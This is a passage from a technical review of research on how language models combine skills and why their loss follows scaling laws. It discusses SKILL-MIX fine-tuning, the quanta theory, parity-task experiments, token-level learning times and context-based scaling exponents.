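Both models became clearly better at combining held-out skills, and they also improved at combining more skills at once than any of the examples did. They scored higher on the held-out skills than on the training skills, perhaps because the training skills were literary and rhetorical, which are harder to combine. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the models learned a general ability to combine skills, which they call a meta-skill.

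Practice on single skills helped much less. It raised Llama's score on single training skills from 52 to 87 percent, but its score on pairs of them fell from 17 to 15 percent. If combining two skills were no harder than using each separately, a model that scored 87 percent on single skills would score about 76 percent on pairs. Part of the gap comes from the length limit, since both skills have to fit in one sentence. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) found in *Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?* that putting examples of simple tasks in a prompt often made models worse at a task that combined them, because the models failed to recognise the combination.

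After training on 8,000 texts that each used one to three skills, Llama scored 30 percent on three-skill combinations of all 101 skills and 11 percent on four-skill combinations. After training on about 10,000 texts that used only one or two skills, it scored 17 percent and 1 percent. These results support the idea that mixing skills in text matters, and Arora and Goyal's expectation that text needing more skills teaches more.

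The size of the gains makes it harder to use SKILL-MIX to test the link with loss. The fine-tuning examples total at most 14 million tokens, while Meta trained Llama 2 on 2 trillion. So little text could hardly have the effect that the theory predicts from a tenfold increase in model size and data. Either fine-tuning created the ability in a way the theory doesn't cover, or it brought out an ability that the chatbot had already learned in pretraining but seldom used. If the second explanation is right, the low scores of 2023 understate what models had learned in pretraining.

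Zhao and colleagues consider their results beyond the scope of the theory, which they take to limit a model to combinations no larger than those in its training text. But the models were also trained on trillions of tokens of ordinary text. Many passages in that text must involve more than three skills, so success with four or five is compatible with the limit.

Because GPT-4 both wrote the examples and graded the results, the researchers repeated the grading with Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus. Claude's grades were higher but also showed an improvement after fine-tuning. On combinations of three skills drawn from the full set, Llama's score rose from 7 to 57 percent by Claude's grades and from 2 to 33 percent by GPT-4's. Both graders gave full marks in 29 percent of cases after fine-tuning. Because of the cost, the researchers did not repeat the runs with different seeds.

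The fine-tuned models did not pass the novelty test on combinations of held-out skills. The test's five-skill threshold is 11 percent for a training set of 2 trillion tokens. With common skills removed and about 1,000 four-skill texts added to the examples, Llama reached 5 percent on the held-out skills and Mistral reached 2 percent. On the training skills, Llama reached 16 percent and Mistral 23 percent.

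The more recent *Skill Neologisms* (2026) describes training Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct separately on two skills it was bad at, statistical syllogism and modus ponens (concluding Q from P and "if P then Q"). Each skill had 300 training examples, which included up to two other skills but never the other target skill. The model learned a special token for each skill and could use the two skills together with high accuracy when a prompt contained both tokens. This is further evidence that models can combine skills they learned separately, but it covers only one pair, and the training examples already mixed each skill with others.

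### Simple and chained tasks during pretraining

Liu, Sun and colleagues followed models' performance on simple and composite tasks through pretraining and accepted only exact answers, so neither instruction tuning nor a lenient grader affects their results. The composite tasks chain steps together, such as translating a word and then writing it in capitals. The nine models include three sizes each of OLMo-2 and Pythia, two families of open models.

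They recorded when each model first reached 80 percent accuracy on each task. Copying came first, followed by changes of case, word endings, translation and finally harder reasoning. The order was similar across models. The rank correlation (1 would mean the same order) averaged 0.81 over 45 pairs of models, including a tenth model, and ranged from 0.64 to 0.93. Tasks that a model never learned share last place, so the correlation also rises when models fail at the same tasks. When the threshold was a fraction of each model's own best score, the average fell to about 0.5. The order in which tasks reach a useful level is therefore similar across models, but the order in which they approach each model's own best score is much less so.

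Of 76 composite cases, 54 appeared no earlier than their components, 19 appeared before one component, and 3 appeared before both. Those last 3 all involve finding a first letter. The simple version of that task uses a whole sentence, while the composite version uses a single word, which may be easier. Composites therefore tend to appear no earlier than their components, but there are many exceptions, some of which may come from the choice of test.

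The usual delay need not conflict with Arora and Goyal's claim that combinations improve almost as fast as single skills, because their guarantee, Corollary 13, allows a very long delay. According to the 2022 formula, a model with 7 billion parameters has an excess loss of 0.52 nats after a completed run on 100 billion tokens, and halving that loss would take about 18 trillion tokens. If the guarantee for single skills held at 100 billion tokens, the same guarantee for pairs might not hold until 18 trillion. Liu, Sun and colleagues followed each model for at most a trillion tokens, so a pair could lag throughout their study without violating the theory.

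The theory's averages imply no delay between learning component skills and combining them, but only because they measure each skill on passages that need many others. Liu and colleagues tested the components by themselves, which makes some delay likely for any learner. If a task has two steps that succeed independently and equally often, each must reach 89 percent before the whole task reaches 80 percent. The study can't show whether real delays are longer than this, because it reports the order in which skills appear rather than the length of the delays. Its tests are also roughly 20 billion tokens apart, which is too far to show short delays.

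The researchers also tried to predict how accuracy on a composite task would change during training. They compared the model's internal activity on that task with its activity on other tasks, and assumed that accuracy follows similar curves on similar tasks. When they used both simple and composite tasks for comparison, the predictions were off by 0.11 on average, where perfect accuracy is 1. When they used only simple tasks, the average error was 0.24, and the error was larger for all nine models. Predictions of the curve's shape worsened less, and for two models they were slightly better with simple tasks alone.

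This suggests that composite tasks share something their components lack, which is consistent with single-skill practice having done little to improve Llama's performance on pairs of skills. But the larger comparison set also contained tasks very similar to the one being predicted, such as the same translation followed by a different change of case. The advantage may come partly from these similar tasks rather than from a general ability to combine skills.

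## Skills learned in order of frequency

Arora and Goyal assume the scaling law. Eric Michaud and colleagues instead derive it by assuming that a model learns each skill suddenly and that some skills are needed far more often than others.

### A learner that only memorises

An earlier model reached the same kind of curve with a learner that never generalizes. Hutter (2021), in *Learning Curve Theory*, imagined a program that sorts items, such as words, into classes. It stores every item it meets along with the right label, so it makes an error only when an item is new. If item i comes up with probability θ_i, the expected error rate after n examples is the sum over all items of

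θ_i (1 − θ_i)^n

because the item has to come up now and must have been missing from all n earlier examples.

Hutter wanted to explain why measured scaling exponents are so small. The error of a model with a fixed number of unknowns typically falls as n^(−1/2) or n^(−1), but language models improve much more slowly. Error can fall more slowly when there are infinitely many items to learn. Suppose the frequency of the item at rank i is proportional to i^−(α+1), with α positive. Word frequencies roughly follow such a power law, known as Zipf's law. After n examples, the learner has seen nearly all items with probability well above 1/n and few with probability well below it, and its error rate falls as n^(−α/(α+1)). A hundred times as many examples cut the error rate by a factor of 10 if α = 1, but by a factor of only about 3 if α = 0.34.

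Hutter showed that the error follows a power law even when frequencies fall exponentially with rank, but the exponent is then 1, which is much steeper than the curves of real models. The small exponents of real models are therefore better evidence for Zipf-like frequencies than the power law itself is.

### Three hypotheses and a power law

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, replaced Hutter's memorised items with skills and made three hypotheses:

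1. The knowledge needed to predict text comes in separate units called quanta, such as a fact or a method of addition. A model has either learned a quantum or not.
2. Some quanta reduce the loss more than others, and well-trained models learn the most useful ones first.
3. The frequencies with which text needs the quanta follow a power law.

For the derivation, number the quanta from the most to the least frequently needed, and assume that each prediction depends on only one of them. The k-th quantum is the relevant one with probability

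p_k = k^−(α+1) / ζ(α+1)

where ζ(α+1) is the sum of k^−(α+1) over all k, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. When a prediction needs a given quantum, the loss is b if the model lacks it and a if the model has it. A model with the first n quanta therefore has an average loss of a, plus b − a times the share of predictions that need a later quantum. Approximating that share by an integral gives

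L_n − a ≈ (b − a) n^−α / (α ζ(α+1))

The constant a is the irreducible loss, so the excess loss falls as n^−α.

Suppose α is 0.34 and lacking a needed quantum adds 3 nats to the loss on a prediction. A model that has learned 1,000 quanta lacks the one it needs on 7.9 percent of predictions, so its excess loss is 0.24 nats. With 10,000 quanta, the excess loss falls to 0.11 nats. One prediction in 37,000 needs the 1,001st quantum. Learning it lowers the loss on those predictions by 3 nats but lowers the average loss by only 0.00008 nats, far too little to see on a plot.

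Michaud and colleagues assume that every missing quantum raises the loss by the same amount on text that requires it. When they instead assume that the increase is larger for rarer quanta, they obtain the same power law with a logarithmic correction.

### Exponents for parameters and data

Michaud and colleagues assume that each quantum takes up the same number of parameters. The number of quanta a model can hold is then proportional to its number of parameters, N, and its excess loss falls as N^−α.

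For scaling with data, they assume that a model needs τ examples of a quantum to learn it. Among D training examples, about D × p_k need the k-th quantum, so the last quantum the model learns, the n-th, satisfies D × p_n = τ. This makes n proportional to (D/τ)^(1/(α+1)), and the excess loss falls as D^(−α/(α+1)). Hutter's learner needs only one example (τ = 1) and has the same exponent, but its loss curve depends more on which examples happen to be sampled. The exponent is also the same for training steps if the time to learn a quantum is inversely proportional to its frequency.

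With α = 0.34, halving the excess loss takes 7.7 times as many quanta. That requires 7.7 times the parameters but 15 times the data, because the additional quanta are rarer.

The theory thus predicts, with no adjustable constants, that if the parameter exponent is α, the data exponent is α/(α+1), which is always smaller. The table compares this prediction with exponents from four fits. The earliest is from the scaling laws for language models that Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published in 2020.

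| Fit | Parameter exponent | Predicted data exponent | Fitted data exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan and colleagues, 2020 | 0.076 | 0.071 | 0.095 |
| Hoffmann and colleagues, 2022 | 0.34 | 0.25 | 0.28 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues' re-fit, 2024 | 0.348 | 0.258 | 0.366 |
| Michaud and colleagues, Pythia models | 0.083 | 0.077 | 0.037 to 0.06 (training steps) |

The prediction is close only to the 2022 constants, which came from a fitting program that had stopped too early. In the re-fit, the data exponent is larger than the parameter exponent, which is impossible under the theory for any α. Before the re-fit, Michaud and colleagues compared exponents from many studies and found them too messy to support or contradict the theory.

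The first and last rows are also poor tests because the theory is about excess loss, while Kaplan and colleagues fitted the total loss without subtracting a constant, and the Pythia exponent seems to describe the total loss too. Using total loss changes the exponent a lot. The 2022 formula, with Hoffmann and colleagues' own constant of 1.69, gives total losses of 3.30 and 2.20 nats for models with 19 million and 2.5 billion parameters trained on 300 billion tokens. A power law through these two totals has an exponent of 0.083, while the size term in the formula has an exponent of 0.34.

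The theory also has to describe what happens when parameters and data are both limited. In its simplest form, whichever runs out first determines how many quanta the model learns, whereas the Chinchilla law adds a penalty for each. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, tested a compromise in which the excess loss is

(A/N + B/U^(1/(α+1)))^α

where U is the number of distinct training tokens and A and B are fitted constants. They trained models of five sizes on four amounts of text, repeating the text as often as gave the best result. The formula's typical error was 0.0125 nats, compared with 0.0265 for a formula of the Chinchilla type, which has one more adjustable constant. An extra constant for how sharply one limit gives way to the other reduced the error to 0.0080.

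These results favour a formula in which model size and data interact, as Videau and colleagues also found. They are weaker evidence about quanta, because the formula assumes the relation between the two exponents. The models had at most 1.4 billion parameters and 400 million distinct tokens, and the most accurate version of the formula gave an irreducible loss of only 0.31 nats, compared with 1.7 to 1.8 in the Chinchilla fits. Fits to such a narrow range of models can't reliably separate the excess loss from the irreducible loss.

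The quanta theory also takes α from measurement and doesn't explain its value. *Neural scaling laws rooted in the data distribution* proposes one explanation using percolation theory, the study of how random links form clusters. In its model, data can form either discrete clusters whose sizes follow a power law, which act like quanta, or one large continuous structure, which produces a scaling law without quanta.

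A rival theory does predict data exponents from text. *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) calculates them from how quickly the correlation between tokens weakens with distance and how quickly the next token becomes more predictable as the model sees more context. The formula has no adjustable constants and closely matched the learning curves of small models trained on children's stories and Wikipedia text. A scaling law is therefore weak evidence for quanta in particular.

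### Five hundred parity tasks

Michaud and colleagues first tested their theory on artificial data built to satisfy its hypotheses. Each example in this "multitask sparse parity" problem has 100 random bits and a label indicating which of 500 subtasks to perform. Each subtask has its own three bit positions, and the network must determine whether the number of ones in those positions is odd or even. With α = 0.4, the most common subtask makes up about a third of the examples, and the rarest about one in 17,000.

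In small networks with a single hidden layer, the loss on each subtask stayed flat for a while during training and then dropped, at different times for different subtasks. The networks learned the subtasks roughly in order of frequency, most frequent first, and the average loss fell smoothly, approximately as a power law. The same pattern appeared across different network sizes and amounts of training data. Many separate drops can therefore add up to a smooth scaling law in a real network, at least when the data consist of separate tasks.

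The exponents matched less well. The loss fell with training steps at an exponent of 0.45, whereas the theory predicts 0.29. One reason is that rare subtasks took less time to learn than expected. Learning time scaled as frequency to the power −0.81 instead of −1, but this alone would raise the predicted exponent only to 0.35. The finite list of subtasks probably explains part of the remaining gap. The derivation assumes an endless list, but a network that has learned 50 of 500 subtasks has much less left to learn, so its loss falls with the number of subtasks learned at an exponent of about 0.66 instead of 0.4.

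The data exponent was also too high when α was small. Michaud and colleagues suspect this is because they measured the loss at its lowest point, before the network had learned some of the rarer subtasks. When they counted the subtasks learned by the end of training, the number grew with data roughly as predicted.

### Looking for quanta in a language model

Real text has no labels showing which quantum is needed to predict each token, so Michaud and colleagues tried to find quanta from a model's gradients. A prediction's gradient describes how its loss would change if each parameter changed slightly. If two predictions rely on the same part of the network, their gradients should point in similar directions.

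They applied this method to the smallest Pythia model, which has 19 million parameters, not counting those that represent tokens. They chose 10,000 tokens that the model predicted with a loss below 0.1 nats, left out those it could have copied from a repeated phrase, and grouped the rest by the angles between their gradients. Many groups made sense. Most contained occurrences of a single token, which the model usually predicted for a consistent reason. One group contained different tokens that followed the same rule, with each being the next number in a numerical sequence.

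If the groups are quanta, their sizes should follow the power law in the third hypothesis. The Pythia parameter exponent of 0.083 implies that size should fall with rank at a slope of −1.08 on logarithmic axes. The measured slope between ranks 100 and 1,000 was −1.24. Michaud and colleagues estimate the uncertainty at 0.2 or more and consider the two values compatible.

This is a weak test because the margin is so wide. If the Pythia exponent describes total loss, the exponent for excess loss should be used instead. A value near 0.34 would give an expected slope of −1.34, which is also compatible with the measured slope. The method also has a bias of unknown size for language models. When Michaud and colleagues applied it to a parity network where the true slope was −1.4, they got about −1.1.

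The sample may also be too small for the ranks used. With a slope of −1.08, the quantum at rank 1,000 would account for at most about one of the 10,000 tokens. A similar slope might appear without any quanta. Word frequencies fall with rank at a slope near −1, so groups that each contain mostly repeats of one token could show roughly the same slope. The groups are better evidence that a model uses the same mechanisms for similar predictions than that its skills have the frequencies the theory requires.

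### How frequency affects learning time

The quanta theory assumes that models learn skills suddenly and in a certain order, but it doesn't derive this from how training works. *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws* (Nam, Fonseca and colleagues, 2024) derives it for a simple model of the parity problem. Every skill is built into the model, and training only adjusts how strongly the model uses each one. The strength of each skill is the product of two adjustable numbers. Each number grows at a rate proportional to the other, so the product grows very slowly at first, then quickly, and levels off as it reaches the right value.

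Every skill follows the same S-shaped curve, but a rarer skill's curve is stretched over a longer time. With five skills and α = 0.6, the second takes about 3 times as long to learn as the first, and the fifth about 13 times as long. The model has the same exponents for parameters, data and training time as the quanta theory. It also has an exponent of α/(α+2) for compute. With α = 0.34, halving the excess loss takes about 120 times the compute, close to the hundredfold increase implied by the Chinchilla law.

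Nam and colleagues compared the model with real networks, which have to discover the skills during training. They allowed for this difference with one constant, which they fitted to a network learning a single skill. The model then predicted when a network trained on all five skills would learn each one as training time, data or network size increased. They obtained similar results for training time with a small transformer.

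However, learning time depends on the training algorithm. In *Physics of Skill Learning*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a network on two parity tasks, one ten times as common as the other. With Adam, a widely used algorithm, the rare task took only about twice as long to learn as the common one, rather than ten times as long.

They explained this with an extreme version of Adam that changes every parameter by the same amount and uses the gradient only to decide the direction. The common task determines nearly all the directions until the network has learned it. That task's gradient then almost disappears, and the rare task determines the directions, however rare it is. In the simplest version, which they call the Domino model, the network learns skills one after another and each takes the same time. The number of skills learned then grows in proportion to training time, and the exponent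 for training steps is α, the same as for parameters.

The Domino model matches the re-fitted Chinchilla exponents of 0.348 and 0.366 better than the quanta theory does, while the quanta theory better matches the original 2022 exponents. On the problem with 500 parity tasks, the best settings of Adam mostly gave exponents between the two predictions. Liu and colleagues show that the relation between exponents depends on the training algorithm as well as on skill frequencies, though they don't claim that the Domino model fully describes scaling.

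In a more detailed version, skills have to share parameters, so learning one can help or harm another. When the frequency of a skill is inversely proportional to its rank, as in the classic form of Zipf's law, the quanta theory and the Domino model both give an exponent of zero. In simulations with shared parameters, the parameter exponent was about 0.34, as in the Chinchilla law. Some skills also got worse as the network learned others, which can't happen if skills are independent.

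### Why larger models keep rare skills

The quanta theory assumes that a model can hold only a certain number of skills. *Why Larger Models Learn More* (Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026) examines how that limit arises during training. It proves that, for a mixture of simple regression tasks, the best network of a given width keeps the features with the highest utility, defined as how often a feature is needed times how much it contributes to its task. Such a network therefore drops rare tasks and the finer details of common ones first.

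A small network learns something from each example of a rare task, but updates from the common tasks overwrite it before the next rare example arrives. A larger network has enough capacity to learn the common tasks almost completely. Their gradients then become weak, so what the network learns about the rare task can build up.

Huang and colleagues tested this in ordinary pretraining by inserting two invented tasks into the text. One was comparing arbitrary tokens by a hidden order, and the other was addition in which numbers wrap around as on a clock. They trained OLMo models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters on up to 210 billion tokens and varied how often the tasks appeared, from about a thousand examples per batch to one every ten batches. Larger models learned the tasks at lower frequencies. They also answered examples absent from training, so they had not merely memorized answers.

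Another experiment varied the spacing of the examples but kept their total number the same. Some models received one example in every batch, and others received 100 in every hundredth batch. The wider the gaps, the worse the models did at the task. The quanta theory's rule for data doesn't predict this, because the rule depends only on how many examples the model has been trained on.

This is the most direct evidence that frequency affects when language models learn a skill, because the researchers controlled the frequency. It agrees with Gu and colleagues' finding that larger models learned invented biographies that made up a smaller share of the text. But both kinds of material have little connection to the surrounding text. Training on related skills might help a model learn a natural skill, and the skill's own frequency would then matter less.

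Skills can also differ in how hard they are to learn. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) extends the quanta theory by letting each skill require its own number of parameters and examples. Both numbers can depend on the architecture, so an architecture that can express more kinds of computation may scale better on the same text.

### Discreteness and independence

Michaud and colleagues say their riskiest assumption is probably that everything a model learns comes in discrete units, which they call quanta. Loss on most tokens falls at several model sizes instead of only one. They can explain this by assuming that such tokens depend on several quanta, but they concede that it may be simpler to treat learning as gradual.

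The scaling law can't establish whether skills are learned suddenly, because it also follows from gradual learning. Suppose that, once the model has seen many examples of a skill, its loss on that skill falls gradually, in inverse proportion to the number of examples. The average loss still falls as D^(−α/(α+1)), because rare skills follow the same curve later than common ones. Almost any curve gives the same exponent, as long as it falls fast enough and depends only on the number of examples, so the exponent comes from the skills' frequencies.

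It is also doubtful that skills are independent of one another. Michaud and colleagues suggest that quanta may form a hierarchy in which some depend on others, and the order in which composite tasks appear in training also suggests this. If so, frequency alone doesn't determine how much data a skill requires. *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features* (2025) discusses an artificial language in which each symbol can expand in m ways at each of L levels. The number of examples needed to learn it grows as m^L, so with four choices per symbol, each additional level quadruples the data required.

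According to the theory, performance on a task improves suddenly if the task depends on one quantum, or on several with similar frequencies, and gradually if its quanta differ widely in frequency. But without a separate way to identify quanta, one can choose them afterwards to match almost any curve. Michaud and colleagues suggest estimating how often a skill would help predict the training text and using that to forecast when models will learn it. Such a forecast would be a much stricter test of the theory than fitting a scaling law.

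### Frequency and combinations

Unlike Arora and Goyal's theory, the quanta theory gives a reason for the scaling law and an order in which models learn skills. But its derivation allows only one skill per prediction, so it doesn't cover combinations of skills, while Arora and Goyal's theory describes passages that need many.

One can try to combine the two theories by assuming each passage needs eight quanta, drawn independently according to their frequencies, and a model succeeds if it has all eight. With α = 0.34, a model with 1,000 quanta succeeds on 52 percent of passages, one with 10,000 on 74 percent, and one with 100,000 on 87 percent. Performance on passages therefore rises gradually even though the model learns each quantum suddenly. When failures are rare, the failure rate is also roughly proportional to the excess loss, as Arora and Goyal assume.

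This works only if a model can combine any quanta it has learned. If each combination is a separate quantum, the theory predicts that models learn most combinations extremely late. For example, two skills that each rank 100th in frequency would occur together about as often as a single skill ranked 26,000th. Zhao and colleagues' chatbots got better at combining skills that had never appeared together in their fine-tuning examples, which is evidence against a separate quantum for every combination.

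## Small steps beneath a smooth loss curve

If the quanta theory is right, a language model's smooth loss curve is an average over many sudden drops, each affecting a small share of the text. Parity networks show this pattern, but their data consisted of separate tasks by design. To look for the pattern in ordinary text, Michaud and colleagues recorded the loss of seven Pythia models, ranging from 19 million to 6.4 billion parameters, on each of about 10 million tokens.

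### Tokens that improve once or several times

On some tokens, the loss dropped at one model size and changed little at the others. Michaud and colleagues call these tokens monogenic, by analogy with traits that depend on a single gene. They call tokens polygenic if the loss improves at several sizes. Polygenic tokens are more common and may depend on several quanta.

Suppose the next word is *Paris*, in a sentence about the capital of France. A small model might give it a probability of 1/1,000. A larger model that has learned to predict a city might give it 1/20, and one that has also learned which city is the capital might give it 9/10. The loss would fall from 6.9 nats to 3.0 and then to 0.1, in two steps at two different model sizes.

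The Pythia results don't establish that such steps are sudden. Each model is on average about 2.6 times as large as the one before, so a drop between neighbouring sizes could be gradual. Michaud and colleagues also note that a sharp drop on a single token could be noise, which only repeated runs with different seeds could rule out. The losses also didn't separate into two groups, learned and unlearned, as they do in parity networks. Losses near zero were the most common, but tokens with losses of about 3.5 to 7 nats contributed most to the average loss.

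### The learning times of single tokens

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) at the Chinese social media company Xiaohongshu followed single tokens much more closely in *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*. They did over 110 training runs and studied each of the three axes in turn.

| Axis | Models | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Training steps | One model with 1.5 billion parameters | Up to 300 billion tokens |
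| Amount of data | 50 runs of a mixture-of-experts model with 290 million parameters | 1 to 35 billion tokens |
| Model size | 60 models trained on 10 billion tokens each | About 400 million to 6 billion parameters |

For each token in a fixed held-out sample, they fitted an S-shaped curve to the loss:

loss at a = final loss + Δ / (1 + e^(λ(a − τ)))

The variable a is the position along the axis, such as the number of training steps. The loss starts on a plateau, falls by a total of Δ, and levels off. The constant λ measures how sharp the fall is, and τ, called the learning time, marks its midpoint. On the data axis τ is an amount of data, and on the size axis it is a model size.

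The rate at which a token's loss falls is a pulse centred on τ, close to zero long before and long after. The slope of the total loss is the average of all these pulses. When Wang and colleagues grouped tokens by learning time and shifted their average pulses to the same centre, the shapes were very similar. They therefore replaced every token's pulse with one average shape, g. If p(τ) is the distribution of learning times, the slope at a should then be

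∫ p(τ) g(a − τ) dτ

The calculation places a copy of the same pulse at every token's learning time and averages the copies. The result closely matched the measured slope on all three axes. In further tests on ordinary transformers with 19 million parameters, using different texts and tokenizers, it accounted for 95.5 to 98.8 percent of the variation in the slope.

The learning times roughly follow a power law, with many tokens learned early and fewer and fewer later. For example, if the excess loss falls as a^−0.28, its slope falls as a^−1.28, so the model must learn about 19 times fewer tokens per thousand steps around step 100,000 than around step 10,000.

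An experiment with arithmetic supports the idea that the shape of the total loss curve depends on when models learn each skill. Wang and colleagues trained small transformers on expressions of ten different lengths, with longer expressions being harder. When there were equal numbers of each length, the average loss fell almost in a straight line instead of following a power law, and the models learned short expressions first.

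### What an S-shaped fit can establish

An S-curve has only one drop, so fitting one can't identify two drops. For the *Paris* token, the fit would give a single learning time, near the larger drop or somewhere between the two. Wang and colleagues say they use the curve to extract the dominant change, without claiming that learning follows it exactly. Their result is therefore compatible with Michaud and colleagues' finding that most tokens improve at several sizes. The curve can capture one large drop and leave out several small ones, or it can slope gently across several drops of similar size.

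The fit allows for gradual learning, since a small λ gives a gentle slope. If all tokens had improved together along the same power-law curve, their fitted learning times would have clustered, and the reconstructed slope would have been a single bump that failed to match the total. The actual match is therefore good evidence that different tokens improve mainly at different times.

A good match to the total is much weaker evidence that each token improves suddenly. Wang and colleagues observe that the exact shape of the pulse matters little to the total, so the match can't confirm that shape. This also follows from the earlier argument that gradual learning can produce the same scaling law. A better test would compare fits with one drop, several drops and a steady decline on the same tokens. Wang and colleagues have published the loss curves of a million tokens, which could be used for this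 comparison.

The drops are also modest. The median drop is about 0.8 nats, which multiplies the probability of the right token by about 2.3, for example from 10 to 23 percent. A model that has "learned" such a token may still predict something else most of the time.

Noise is less of a concern than in the Pythia analysis. Wang and colleagues compared three runs with different seeds and found that the same token's loss fell at a similar time in each run, although they showed this only for selected examples.

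### Whether a learning time belongs to a skill

Wang and colleagues measured when a model learns tokens, not when it learns skills. They suggest that a model learns a token when it acquires the last of the regularities needed to predict it. On this view, the learning time of *Paris* would be when the model learned the capital of France, and would not reflect the model's earlier progress in learning to expect a city. A model could also learn two tokens at the same time even if they depend on different skills.

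Even on an artificial task, the loss can drop more than once. Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026), in *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, built tasks that each combine two parity problems, one of them shared with other tasks. In their example, the loss fell to about half a bit (0.35 nats) when the network had learned one parity problem, then to near zero when it learned the other. A single S-curve would not show this intermediate stage.

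Learning times vary as one would expect if models learned common skills first. Wang and colleagues found that models learned frequent tokens earlier than rare ones, and books and general web text earlier than code. The models also learned a token later if predicting it well required a longer stretch of preceding text. But a token's frequency can differ from that of the skill needed to predict it. For example, *Paris* is a common word, yet predicting it can depend on a rarely mentioned fact.

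The width of the pulses is harder to reconcile with some versions of the quanta theory. In Nam and colleagues' solvable model, a skill learned ten times later also takes ten times as long to learn. Wang and colleagues found that early and late pulses had similar widths, and the drops for code, which came last, were about 14 percent sharper than the overall median. This looks more like the Domino model, in which skills are learned one after another and each takes equally long, though Wang and colleagues measured tokens rather than skills.

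To explain why learning times follow a power law, Wang and colleagues suppose that language has levels of regularities, where each level has more regularities than the one below but uses each of them less often. If each level has twice as many regularities, each used a third as often, the share of text that depends on a level falls by a third from one level to the next. If learning time is also inversely proportional to frequency, it triples with each level, and the excess loss falls with an exponent of log(1.5)/log(3), or 0.37. Minniti and colleagues propose a similar explanation. Such levels would account for the skill frequencies that the quanta theory assumes, but nobody has measured them in real text.

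### Using learning times to speed up training

Wang and colleagues tested whether learning times from one training run could help choose the text for another. They first trained a reference model with 290 million parameters and estimated learning times for a billion tokens of candidate text. They then resumed training from step 2,000 with a new mixture. It contained more samples in which many tokens had learning times between steps 2,000 and 3,800, and fewer samples with few such tokens. The model reached a given loss on held-out text 11 percent faster than with the original mixture.

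In another experiment, they trained a model on 5 billion tokens and kept adjusting the mixture to favour the samples whose loss they expected to fall most. This gave a speed-up of about 1.12 times. They forecast each sample's loss by fitting a smooth power law, not an S-curve, so the speed-up shows that knowing when text will be useful helps training, but not that models learn the text in steps.

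In the arithmetic experiments, Wang and colleagues moved 10 percentage points of the training mixture from examples the model had learned long before to examples it was about to learn. The model then reached a target loss 2.3 to 5.6 times as fast, depending on the stage of training. Individual drops in loss came earlier but were no steeper. This is direct evidence that the frequency of examples affects when a model learns them, as the quanta theory requires.

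### Changes hidden by averaging over directions

Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, tried to separate the skills behind a polygenic token. Training moves a model's parameters in many directions at once. Movement in one direction changes a token's loss by roughly the slope in that direction times the distance moved, plus a correction for curvature. Adding up these changes over training gives each token a separate curve for each direction. The researchers chose directions in which the loss had the most curvature, then grouped tokens with similar curves. A token can belong to a different group in each direction, so the method can link it to several skills.

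They tested this on a three-layer transformer with 9 million parameters that learned to add three-digit numbers. The known skills were handling each digit position and carrying a 1 from the previous column. When they grouped tokens by ordinary loss curves, they recovered the digit positions fairly well, but at most about 51 percent of the tokens in any group involved carrying. When they used the separate directions instead, the best group reached 97 percent. Choosing the best of many groups somewhat favours the new method, but an older method that follows single parameters reached only 79 percent.

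On Wikipedia text, 22 of the 26 directions examined in a model with 40 million parameters produced groups with simple grammatical descriptions. One group consisted of places where *to* or *from* follows the first clause of a sentence. In another direction, the loss on noun phrases that rename the preceding noun fell as the loss on similar phrases in lists rose, and vice versa, so averaging over both would hide much of the change.

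Kangaslahti and colleagues conclude that models go through many breakthroughs that don't show in the total loss, but their evidence that these are sudden is limited. They date a breakthrough to the moment a curve accelerates most, and even a gentle curve has such a moment. A sharp drop in one direction also doesn't mean that the model's predictions changed sharply, because movement in other directions can offset it. The experiments are better evidence that several changes at different times contribute to the loss on one token. The researchers have tried the method only on small models and regard the best choice of directions as an open question.

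### Sudden changes in grammar

Researchers can use grammar to define groups of examples in advance. Michaelov and Arnett (2025), in *Disaggregation Reveals Hidden Training Dynamics*, tested whether models choose the right verb in sentences such as "The athletes near the bike know", where the singular noun *bike* might suggest *knows*. They used Pythia models with 14 to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds for each size, and compared accuracy on sentences with singular and plural subjects and different nouns between the subject and the verb.

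For the verb *to be*, the models at first almost always preferred *is*, the more common form. Between about steps 128 and 512, accuracy rose sharply on sentences with plural subjects, unless a singular noun came just before the verb, and fell sharply on sentences with a singular subject followed by a plural noun. The models had apparently begun to match the verb to the nearest noun. Accuracy later improved on all sentence types. The pattern was reversed for most other verbs, whose plural form is more common.

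An average can hide this change. Consider six types of sentence: singular and plural subjects alone, and each with a singular or plural noun between the subject and the verb. A model that always chooses *is* gets three types right, or 50 percent. A model that always matches the nearest noun gets four right, or 67 percent. Moving from the first rule to the second corrects every sentence of two types but makes every sentence of a third type wrong, so the average rises by only 17 points.

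This change differs from the addition of a quantum because it replaces one rule with another and makes some predictions worse. It resembles the dip that Dahiya and Blondin found in Pythia's handling of names. Michaelov and Arnett describe their study as exploratory. Accuracy also depends only on which form has the higher probability, so a gradual shift can look abrupt. But the study used ten seeds per model size, so a single unusual run can't explain the main pattern.

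### Scaling exponents from the length of context

These models learned grammar in order, from common words to neighbouring words to longer dependencies. This order fits the theory of Cagnetta and colleagues, which predicts data exponents without reference to skills. They assume that a model can use a link between distant tokens only when it has enough data to distinguish the link from chance.

The correlation between tokens n positions apart weakens as n^−β. In a training set of P tokens, chance alone produces correlations of about 1/√P. A model can therefore detect links up to a distance proportional to P^(1/(2β)). Knowing more context also makes the next token more predictable, and the remaining avoidable uncertainty falls as n^−γ. Combining the two gives an excess loss that falls as

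P^(−γ/(2β))

For TinyStories, a collection of simple machine-written stories, γ is 0.325 and β is 0.88, which gives a data exponent of 0.185. Doubling the usable context takes about 3.4 times as much data and removes about 20 percent of the excess loss. For Wikipedia text, the predicted exponent is 0.141. When Cagnetta and colleagues measured the loss separately for each context length and rescaled the curves with the same two constants, the curves nearly coincided.

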